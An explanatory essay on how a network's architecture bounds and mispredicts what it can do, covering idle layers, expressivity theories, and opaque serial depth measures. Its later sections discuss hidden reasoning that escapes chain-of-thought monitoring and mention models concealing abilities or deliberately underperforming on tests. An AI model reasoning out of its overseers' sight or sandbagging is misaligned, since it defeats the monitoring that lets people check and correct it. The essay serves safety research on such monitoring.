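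Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin made this idea famous with their lottery-ticket experiments in 2018. They trained small image networks, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their original starting values and trained again. After repeating this process, they found subnetworks with less than 10 to 20 percent of the weights that reached the accuracy of the full network. The same subnetworks learned more slowly and less well from new random starting values. Frankle and Carbin proposed that the successful subnetworks had started with lucky values.

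Later work weakened the claim about lucky starting values. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found that the original starting values gave no advantage over random ones when they trained with a larger learning rate. Frankle and other colleagues then tested larger networks, such as ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. When they deleted a large share of the weights, resetting the rest to their starting values no longer worked, but resetting them to their values from slightly later in training did. The full network therefore seems to do something useful early in training that the smaller one can't easily do alone.

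These experiments support the objection but don't show how often it applies. Finding a winning subnetwork requires training the full network first, so the method can't show that the deleted weights were never needed. Schoots and colleagues' narrowest fully connected network also trained as well as the widest, so spare parts aren't always necessary.

### Perhaps the task needs only a few parts

Some networks leave parts unused because the task doesn't require them. Rende and colleagues built a simplified attention model in which n layers can represent interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, or 2, 3 and 5 tokens for one, two and three layers. When they trained three layers on data with four-token interactions, the third layer began learning before the second, and the second before the first. On data with only two-token interactions, the first layer's weights shrank to zero. For a two-layer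 version with normally distributed data, they prove that even a tiny amount of weight decay makes zero the only stable value for the first layer's weights.

In this model the early layers are the last to be used, but in most large language models the late layers seem to do the least. Those late layers are probably idle for another reason, such as the growth of the residual stream.

Ordinary text also probably needs more than a few parts. In the two-route example, the first route removes all the error, but no component of a language model comes close to that. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the next word is partly random, and idle parts can't learn anything consistent from it. The small gains from Fu and colleagues' penalty on unequal use of heads suggest that the rest of the error could train those parts.

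## What does an architecture tell us about what a model can do?

People draw three kinds of conclusion from a model's architecture: limits on what it could do with any weights, estimates of what it does now, and forecasts of what it could learn with further training. When a trained model leaves parts of its architecture unused, the limits still hold, but the estimates become unreliable and the forecasts remain uncertain.

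Suppose a task takes 30 dependent steps, each layer can carry out one of them, and the model must answer in a single pass without writing out intermediate steps. A 24-layer model can't solve the task, whatever its weights. This holds even if half of its layers are idle, because idle layers can only reduce what it does. A 48-layer model has enough layers, but if only 20 of them build on one another's results, it fails too, and a prediction of success based on the layer count would be wrong. We can't tell from either the layer count or the measurement of 20 whether fine-tuning would bring ten more layers into use.

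Idle parts allow a better estimate of what a model can do. If a part never affects the output, a smaller network without that part could compute the same thing, so the smaller network's limits also apply to the trained model. But this holds only for the kinds of input on which the part is idle, and only until someone trains the model further.

### What no setting of the weights can do

Complexity theorists study limits of this kind, and *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one with the shell game. Five cups stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. The network must work out where each cup is after n swaps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for every n if, as is standardly conjectured, two classes of logic circuits called TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The order of the swaps matters, and a fixed number of attention layers can't fully account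 for the order of arbitrarily many swaps. A recurrent network can update its record of the cups after every swap.

Not every recurrent design can do this. Ignoring fading, each token in the Gated DeltaNet rule that Qwen3.5 uses multiplies the memory by I − βkkᵀ. With β = 1 and k = (1, −1)/√2, this replaces both entries of the pair (3, 7) with their average, 5, so their order is lost. Olmo Hybrid doubles the subtracted term, multiplying the memory by I − 2βkkᵀ, which with the same β and k swaps the entries to give (7, 3).

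A recurrent network with a fixed memory of s bits can't distinguish all lists of more than s bits, so, unlike a transformer, it can't reliably look up an arbitrary entry in such a list. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid of the two can solve a task that neither can solve alone. In this task, a program swaps the values of five variables n times and then uses one of them to pick an entry from a list. The hybrid can either track the swaps and then look up the entry, or look up the entries for all five values and then apply the swaps to those entries.

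These results concern arbitrarily long inputs, so the theorem doesn't rule out a transformer with a few dozen layers that handles very long games. Swaps can be combined in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, which takes only ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training would produce such a transformer.

In small experiments, the trained networks failed where the theory predicts. The transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of swaps grew, the recurrent network's dropped on long lists, and only the hybrid remained accurate on the combined task. The transformer's quick drop could still reflect what it learned as much as what its architecture can express.

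### Hand-built and trained networks

One way to separate what a network can express from what it learns is to set its weights by hand and compare the result with a trained network. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) does this with graph attention networks, in which every node of a graph holds a vector and updates it by attending to its neighbors. The smallest hand-built network has about 500 weights and runs Bellman–Ford, an algorithm that finds shortest paths. Each node stores four numbers: its distance from the start, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on its path, and its own label. At every step, each node records the shortest route available through its neighbors.

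They also trained networks on Bellman–Ford and two other algorithms. Breadth-first search explores all neighbors at once, so many of its steps can happen in parallel. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before turning back, so its steps must happen in order. The table shows accuracy on longer inputs than the networks saw in training. The last column is for networks that did not also learn to predict the algorithm's intermediate states.

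| Algorithm | Average (%) | Best run (%) | Average without intermediate states (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6 | 92.2 | 90.1 |
| Depth-first search | 11.8 | 21.0 | 16.5 |

All three reached about 99 percent on the lengths used in training. The longer and more complicated records of intermediate states in depth-first search didn't explain its low score. Breadth-first search still reached 92.9 percent when its records showed one neighbor at a time, and depth-first search stayed at 11.7 percent with simplified records. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that training finds shallow, parallel algorithms more easily than sequential ones.

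The comparison is cleanest for Bellman–Ford, where a hand-built network computes the exact answer and the trained ones fall short. But the hand-built network has two additions to the standard design, one of which lets nodes store information about edge lengths. The paper presents compiled weights only for Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search, so the poor result on depth-first search may partly reflect a limit of the architecture. A graph attention network updates every node at once, which doesn't suit depth-first search because that algorithm should leave most nodes unchanged.

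A network could also score well without having learned the intended algorithm. The trained networks' attention resembled the hand-built pattern only in the first steps, and accuracy wasn't strongly related to how closely a network followed the algorithm. Someone who knew that the architecture could run Bellman–Ford and saw a score of 90 percent might wrongly conclude that the network was running it.

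### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

In the broadest test so far, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026), Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson used each of seven theories to classify 19 simple tasks as easy or hard for a transformer, then trained transformers on the tasks. Each network had four layers and a width of 256. A task counted as easy if at least one run got at least 90 percent of the way from chance to perfect accuracy on the longest inputs, usually 256 items. In a second experiment, they trained networks on inputs of up to 32 items and tested them on inputs of up to 256. In a third, they tested five pretrained language models, which answered without written reasoning.

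The table shows how many results each theory predicted correctly. The last row is a simple baseline for comparison.

| Theory | What it assumes a transformer can do | Trained from scratch (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Pretrained models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Read one earlier position per head | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | Whatever shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can do | 12 | 8 | 8 |
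| TC⁰ | The same, with added gates that can count | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Count the earlier tokens that meet a condition | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Exchange messages between positions and compute without limit at each one | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Pass a short summary and a few chosen tokens forward | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| None: call every task hard | | 11 | 10 | 15 |

The seventh theory, based on how sensitive the correct answer is to small changes in the input, covers only nine tasks, and its predictions were right for six of them in the first experiment.

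Predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions matched the first experiment, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. We would expect this if the theories describe limits. An "easy" prediction means that someone has constructed a solution by hand, or only that the theory doesn't rule one out, and training may not find it. The two most permissive theories, TC⁰ and MPC, predicted that 17 of the 19 tasks would be easy and did slightly worse than the baseline.

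Some tasks were hard to learn, as predicted, but not for the predicted reason. Several theories imply that a transformer can't compute parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. But there are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a lookup table would be enough at that length. With 65,536 training examples, the networks still got only 50 to 59 percent of them right, so they had trouble even fitting the training data. The sensitivity theory explains this better. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the average sensitivity of parity on n bits is n, while that of a majority vote grows only as √n. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved that high sensitivity makes solutions sharp and isolated, so that a small change to the weights ruins them. This should make them hard for gradient descent to find.

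Other predictions failed because a theory left out something that real attention does. Theories in which a head reads only one position predict that the majority vote is hard, but the networks learned it and still solved it on inputs eight times as long as those in training. C-RASP allows counting but no search for matching content, so it predicts that the copying task of induction heads is hard, yet the networks learned that too. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for one family of lookup tasks, a C-RASP program must grow exponentially with the size of the key, while the width of a single ordinary attention head needs to grow only in proportion to key size.

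Learning also depended on details that none of the theories include. Checking whether two graph nodes share an edge is a simple lookup, but the networks failed to learn it from the final answer alone. They succeeded when training gave them feedback on every edge. On balanced brackets with no limit on nesting, one of 135 runs learned a solution that worked at every length tested. The other runs differed from it in size, in how they encoded positions, or only in their random seed.

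This is a reason to be cautious about limits inferred from failed training. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) derives an accuracy ceiling for reasoning from a model's layer count and width, and states that no amount of training changes it. The thesis reports ceilings between 19 and 31 for twelve transformer architectures and finds that fine-tuning recovered less than four percentage points. Showing that training can't change the ceiling requires a proof that covers every setting of the weights. Failed fine-tuning isn't enough, because a different training signal might have worked, as it did for the graph edges.

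### From a possible solution to a learnable one

One way to connect the two questions is to ask how many examples a network needs to learn a program that it can express. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, do this for C-RASP programs. They imagine choosing all the weights at random, over and over, until a network makes no errors on the training examples. If a small transformer could run the program, then for an error rate below ε with high confidence, the number of examples required is at most about

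L · d · log Q / ε

where L is the number of layers, d is the width and Q is the number of values that each weight can take. With 10 layers and a width of 1,000, L · d is 10,000. A standard argument that counts all the weights would give L · d², or 10 million.

The improvement comes from parts that the solution doesn't use. A wide network can run the small program as long as certain weights are zero, which keeps the surplus heads and neurons from interfering. The remaining surplus weights can take any value, so many settings of the large network compute the same small program, and it is easier to find one by chance.

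A random guess is still extremely unlikely to succeed on any one try. If the solution fixes 1,000 weights with 16 possible values each, the probability is 16⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The bound limits how much data the method needs, not how long it takes, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues neither analyze gradient descent nor run experiments. The difference between data and time matters in the parity result, where the networks had plenty of data and still didn't find a solution.

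### A more expressive model at scale

Merrill and colleagues also tested whether greater expressivity helps a full-sized language model. They argue that designers should make architectures as expressive as possible while keeping them trainable and fast, and rely on training to find the right solution. Their model, Olmo Hybrid, has 7.0 billion parameters, close to the 6.8 billion of Olmo 3, the transformer they compared it with. Three-quarters of its layers use Gated DeltaNet with the factor of 2 instead of sliding-window attention. They trained it on up to 6 trillion tokens, with a few other small changes to the recipe.

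The hybrid reached Olmo 3's final MMLU score with 49 percent fewer tokens and the same loss on web text with 35 percent fewer. The theory is less successful at predicting where the gains appear. Its main example is tracking the variables in a program, but after the main stage of training the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code (17.1 against 19.6) and higher on math (27.0 against 23.3). On a separate programming test, it scored 2.9 against Olmo 3's 6.3. After a further stage of training on selected data, the two models were nearly level on code, while the hybrid's lead on a harder version of MMLU grew to 6.5 points.

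Code benchmarks mostly measure how well a model writes programs, not how well it tracks what a program does, so the theory could still be right about tracking. But the comparison can't show that the model tracks states, or that doing so caused the gains. The new layers also carry information from the whole text, whereas the old ones used only a window of recent tokens. On a long-text test at 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method of extending the context. The released hybrid scored 85.0 with a different method, so that change accounts for more than half of its 14-point lead. Comparing two hybrids that differ only in the factor of 2 would isolate the effect of being able to perform swaps.

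### Counting the longest chain of computation

Architectural limits also matter to safety researchers, because people can read a model's long reasoning if the model has to write it out. Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent computation between readable points, limits how much reasoning can happen outside the text. Google DeepMind's *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026) defines this depth precisely by treating the model as a circuit.

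Each gate in the circuit performs a simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a smooth function. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. Adding k numbers takes ⌈log₂ k⌉ steps because the additions can happen in pairs. Multiplying two vectors of 1,152 entries entry by entry and summing the results therefore takes 1 + 11 = 12 steps. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

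For the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 26 layers, the calculation goes as follows. In a layer with sliding-window attention, the attention has a depth of 71, the MLP 28, four normalizations 68 together, and the two additions to the residual stream 2, for a total of 169. A layer with full attention has a depth of 181 at the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens. With 48 more steps for reading the token and producing the output, the bound is

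22 · 169 + 4 · 181 + 48 = 4,490

The larger models follow the same pattern.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | Per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

Within this family, the measure is close to a layer count multiplied by 180. It is more useful for comparing different kinds of architecture. If a model feeds its own vectors back as unreadable thoughts, the depth is multiplied by the number of thoughts. If it can store unreadable vectors in a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, the number of layers and tokens no longer limits the depth.

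Normalization makes up 40 percent of the depth of a sliding-window layer and only rescales vectors, so a depth of 4,490 does not mean 4,490 steps of reasoning. To show that the model cannot do a particular task, one would also need to know that the task requires more depth than the model has. The paper cites results of this kind, such as one for a form of planning, but they are asymptotic and depend on unproven conjectures.

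### A measure that developers can fix before training

The result also depends on what counts as readable. Reinforcement learning can make written reasoning harder to follow, and it isn't obvious at what point it stops being a readable step. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a November 2026 paper, avoids this problem by looking at where the tokens came from. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

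- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Its outputs have not expanded beyond the tokens that got their meaning from that training.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

Training also must not send gradients from later computation back through the point. Ordinary reinforcement learning, prompting and distillation don't affect whether a point qualifies, even if the reasoning becomes garbled. The architecture, the training recipe and how the developer plans to run the model are therefore enough to determine the depth before training starts.

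Redwood also uses a more permissive circuit, in which any function of two 32-bit numbers counts as one step. This brings the bound for Gemma 3 1B down from 4,490 to 1,954, so figures from the two methods aren't comparable. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 · (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed bound. Doubling the number of layers doubles the result, but doubling the width adds only 4 per layer, or about 5 percent.

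Some designs that look alike have different depths by this measure. Mamba usually runs token by token, like a classic recurrent network, but the same result can be computed for the tokens in parallel, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's. Running a whole network k times for each token multiplies the depth by k.

Redwood considers DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high score a flaw in the definition of depth. The model performs two repeated normalizations in each of its 61 layers, and each adds 100 steps to the depth, for a total of 12,200. Each normalization handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could hardly perform any hidden reasoning. Excluding these operations shortens the longest path by 25 percent.

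### Why a loose limit can still be useful

Neither measure accounts for how much of its available depth a trained model uses. A looped model whose later passes change nothing gets the same score as one that reasons until the last pass. This is useful to someone deciding whether to build or deploy a model. The limit stays the same if testers choose different inputs, if the model conceals an ability, or if someone later trains idle layers to do more, all of which could change the measured use.

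Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows how far apart a limit and an estimate can be. It writes a block of tokens at once and revises it in repeated steps. Each step passes the next one the tokens and, for every position, a vector that isn't directly readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* puts the depth at up to 608,016 if the vectors count as unreadable, which is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma 4 model.

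That calculation assumes the maximum of 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16. When the researchers reduced each vector to a mixture of at most eight likely tokens, scores on coding, math and science tests did not fall. Most of these tokens seem to be guesses at the final text. If the tokens count as readable, the bound drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

The experiments are good evidence that the trained model currently makes little use of the freedom the vectors provide, at least on tasks like those tested. They don't settle what the same design would do after more training, and the researchers warn that extensive reinforcement learning on outcomes might make the vectors much less readable. Redwood classifies DiffusionGemma as having high depth for this kind of reason. The higher figure is relevant to whether the design could allow hidden reasoning in future versions,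 but the experiments are better evidence about whether this model hides its reasoning.

A cautious rule based on the limit alone would count DeepSeek's harmless normalizations against it, and could miss problems unrelated to depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood notes that Astra's written reasoning is nevertheless much less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models. Depth may be part of the cause, since Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

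### Can later training put idle parts to work?

Finding parts idle on a benchmark doesn't show that the model lacks an ability, because a different input is sometimes enough to engage them. The five attention heads that hardly matter for general tasks in Llama-3.1-8B are essential for arithmetic. Some backup heads in GPT-2 start retrieving names when the usual heads are removed. Neither case requires further training.

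The evidence on whether further training makes a model use more of its architecture is mixed. Curth and colleagues' full fine-tuning on family stories gives the clearest sign that it can bring more layers into use, although the models lost their general language ability. Window dropout also made converted hybrids depend on a linear route that they otherwise did not use. But in Csordás and colleagues' experiment, arithmetic training barely changed how Llama 3.2 3B used its depth, and Hu and colleagues found no increase in effective depth from training on long chains of reasoning.

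These results might share an explanation. In the experiments on hybrids and family stories, the model had to produce the answer without help from the window or from written steps. A model that can write out its reasoning has an easier way to lower its loss, so training may leave the spare layers unused, much as the faster route in the two-weight example keeps the slower one from growing. The arithmetic experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, and the studies differ in model size and in their measures of depth.

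If the explanation is right, training a model to write less should make it do more of its reasoning in each pass. In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues gradually removed the written steps while training GPT-2 small to multiply. The model learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without any written steps, with up to 99 percent accuracy, whereas standard training failed beyond four digits. The architecture was the same, so testing only the conventionally trained model would have badly underestimated what its 12 layers could learn to do. The accuracy figures don't show whether the model used layers that had been idle or used the active ones differently.

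Redwood's measure gives the same depth before and after such training because the training adds no layers. The measure is still correct as a limit, since it always allowed for these abilities. But a developer who watched only this number would miss that the model had learned to do more of its reasoning out of sight.

Direct tests of these abilities are also hard to interpret. A model may fail to answer without written reasoning because it can't, because it doesn't try, or because it deliberately underperforms. Light fine-tuning may not reveal an existing ability, while heavy fine-tuning may create a new one. A good score after fine-tuning therefore shows that the model can learn the task, but not always that it could do it before.

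Further training can also make a network lose an ability that its architecture supports and its starting weights already implement. When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued training networks from hand-built weights, the networks sometimes drifted away from the correct algorithm, depending on the order of the training data.

### Parameter counts

The number of parameters limits how much a model can store. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each can't hold more than 14 gigabytes of arbitrary facts in its weights. But the parameter count, like the layer count, includes idle parts, so it can overstate what the model has stored or can do. Idle weights may still help with later training, but the count alone doesn't show how much.

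Parameter counts are also a poor guide to serial depth. In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token, so a model with 16 times as many would typically be only twice as deep. This pattern has exceptions. In the comparison of Gemma 4 models, the mixture-of-experts version with 26 billion parameters had a bound of 21,235, against 13,750 for the dense version with 31 billion. DeepMind's earlier paper, from March, suggested that mixture-of-experts models have lower depth than dense ones, but it compared a 28-layer mixture-of-experts model on a text of 512 tokens with a 48-layer dense model at its full context.

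Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers, which would have about 3 million weights in a standard design, learned to take a majority vote over 256 items. None of the five pretrained language models could do this reliably over 128 items without written reasoning. The comparison isn't fair, because the small networks trained on thousands of examples of this one task while the language models saw three in a prompt. But it does show that the larger models didn't fail for lack of parameters.
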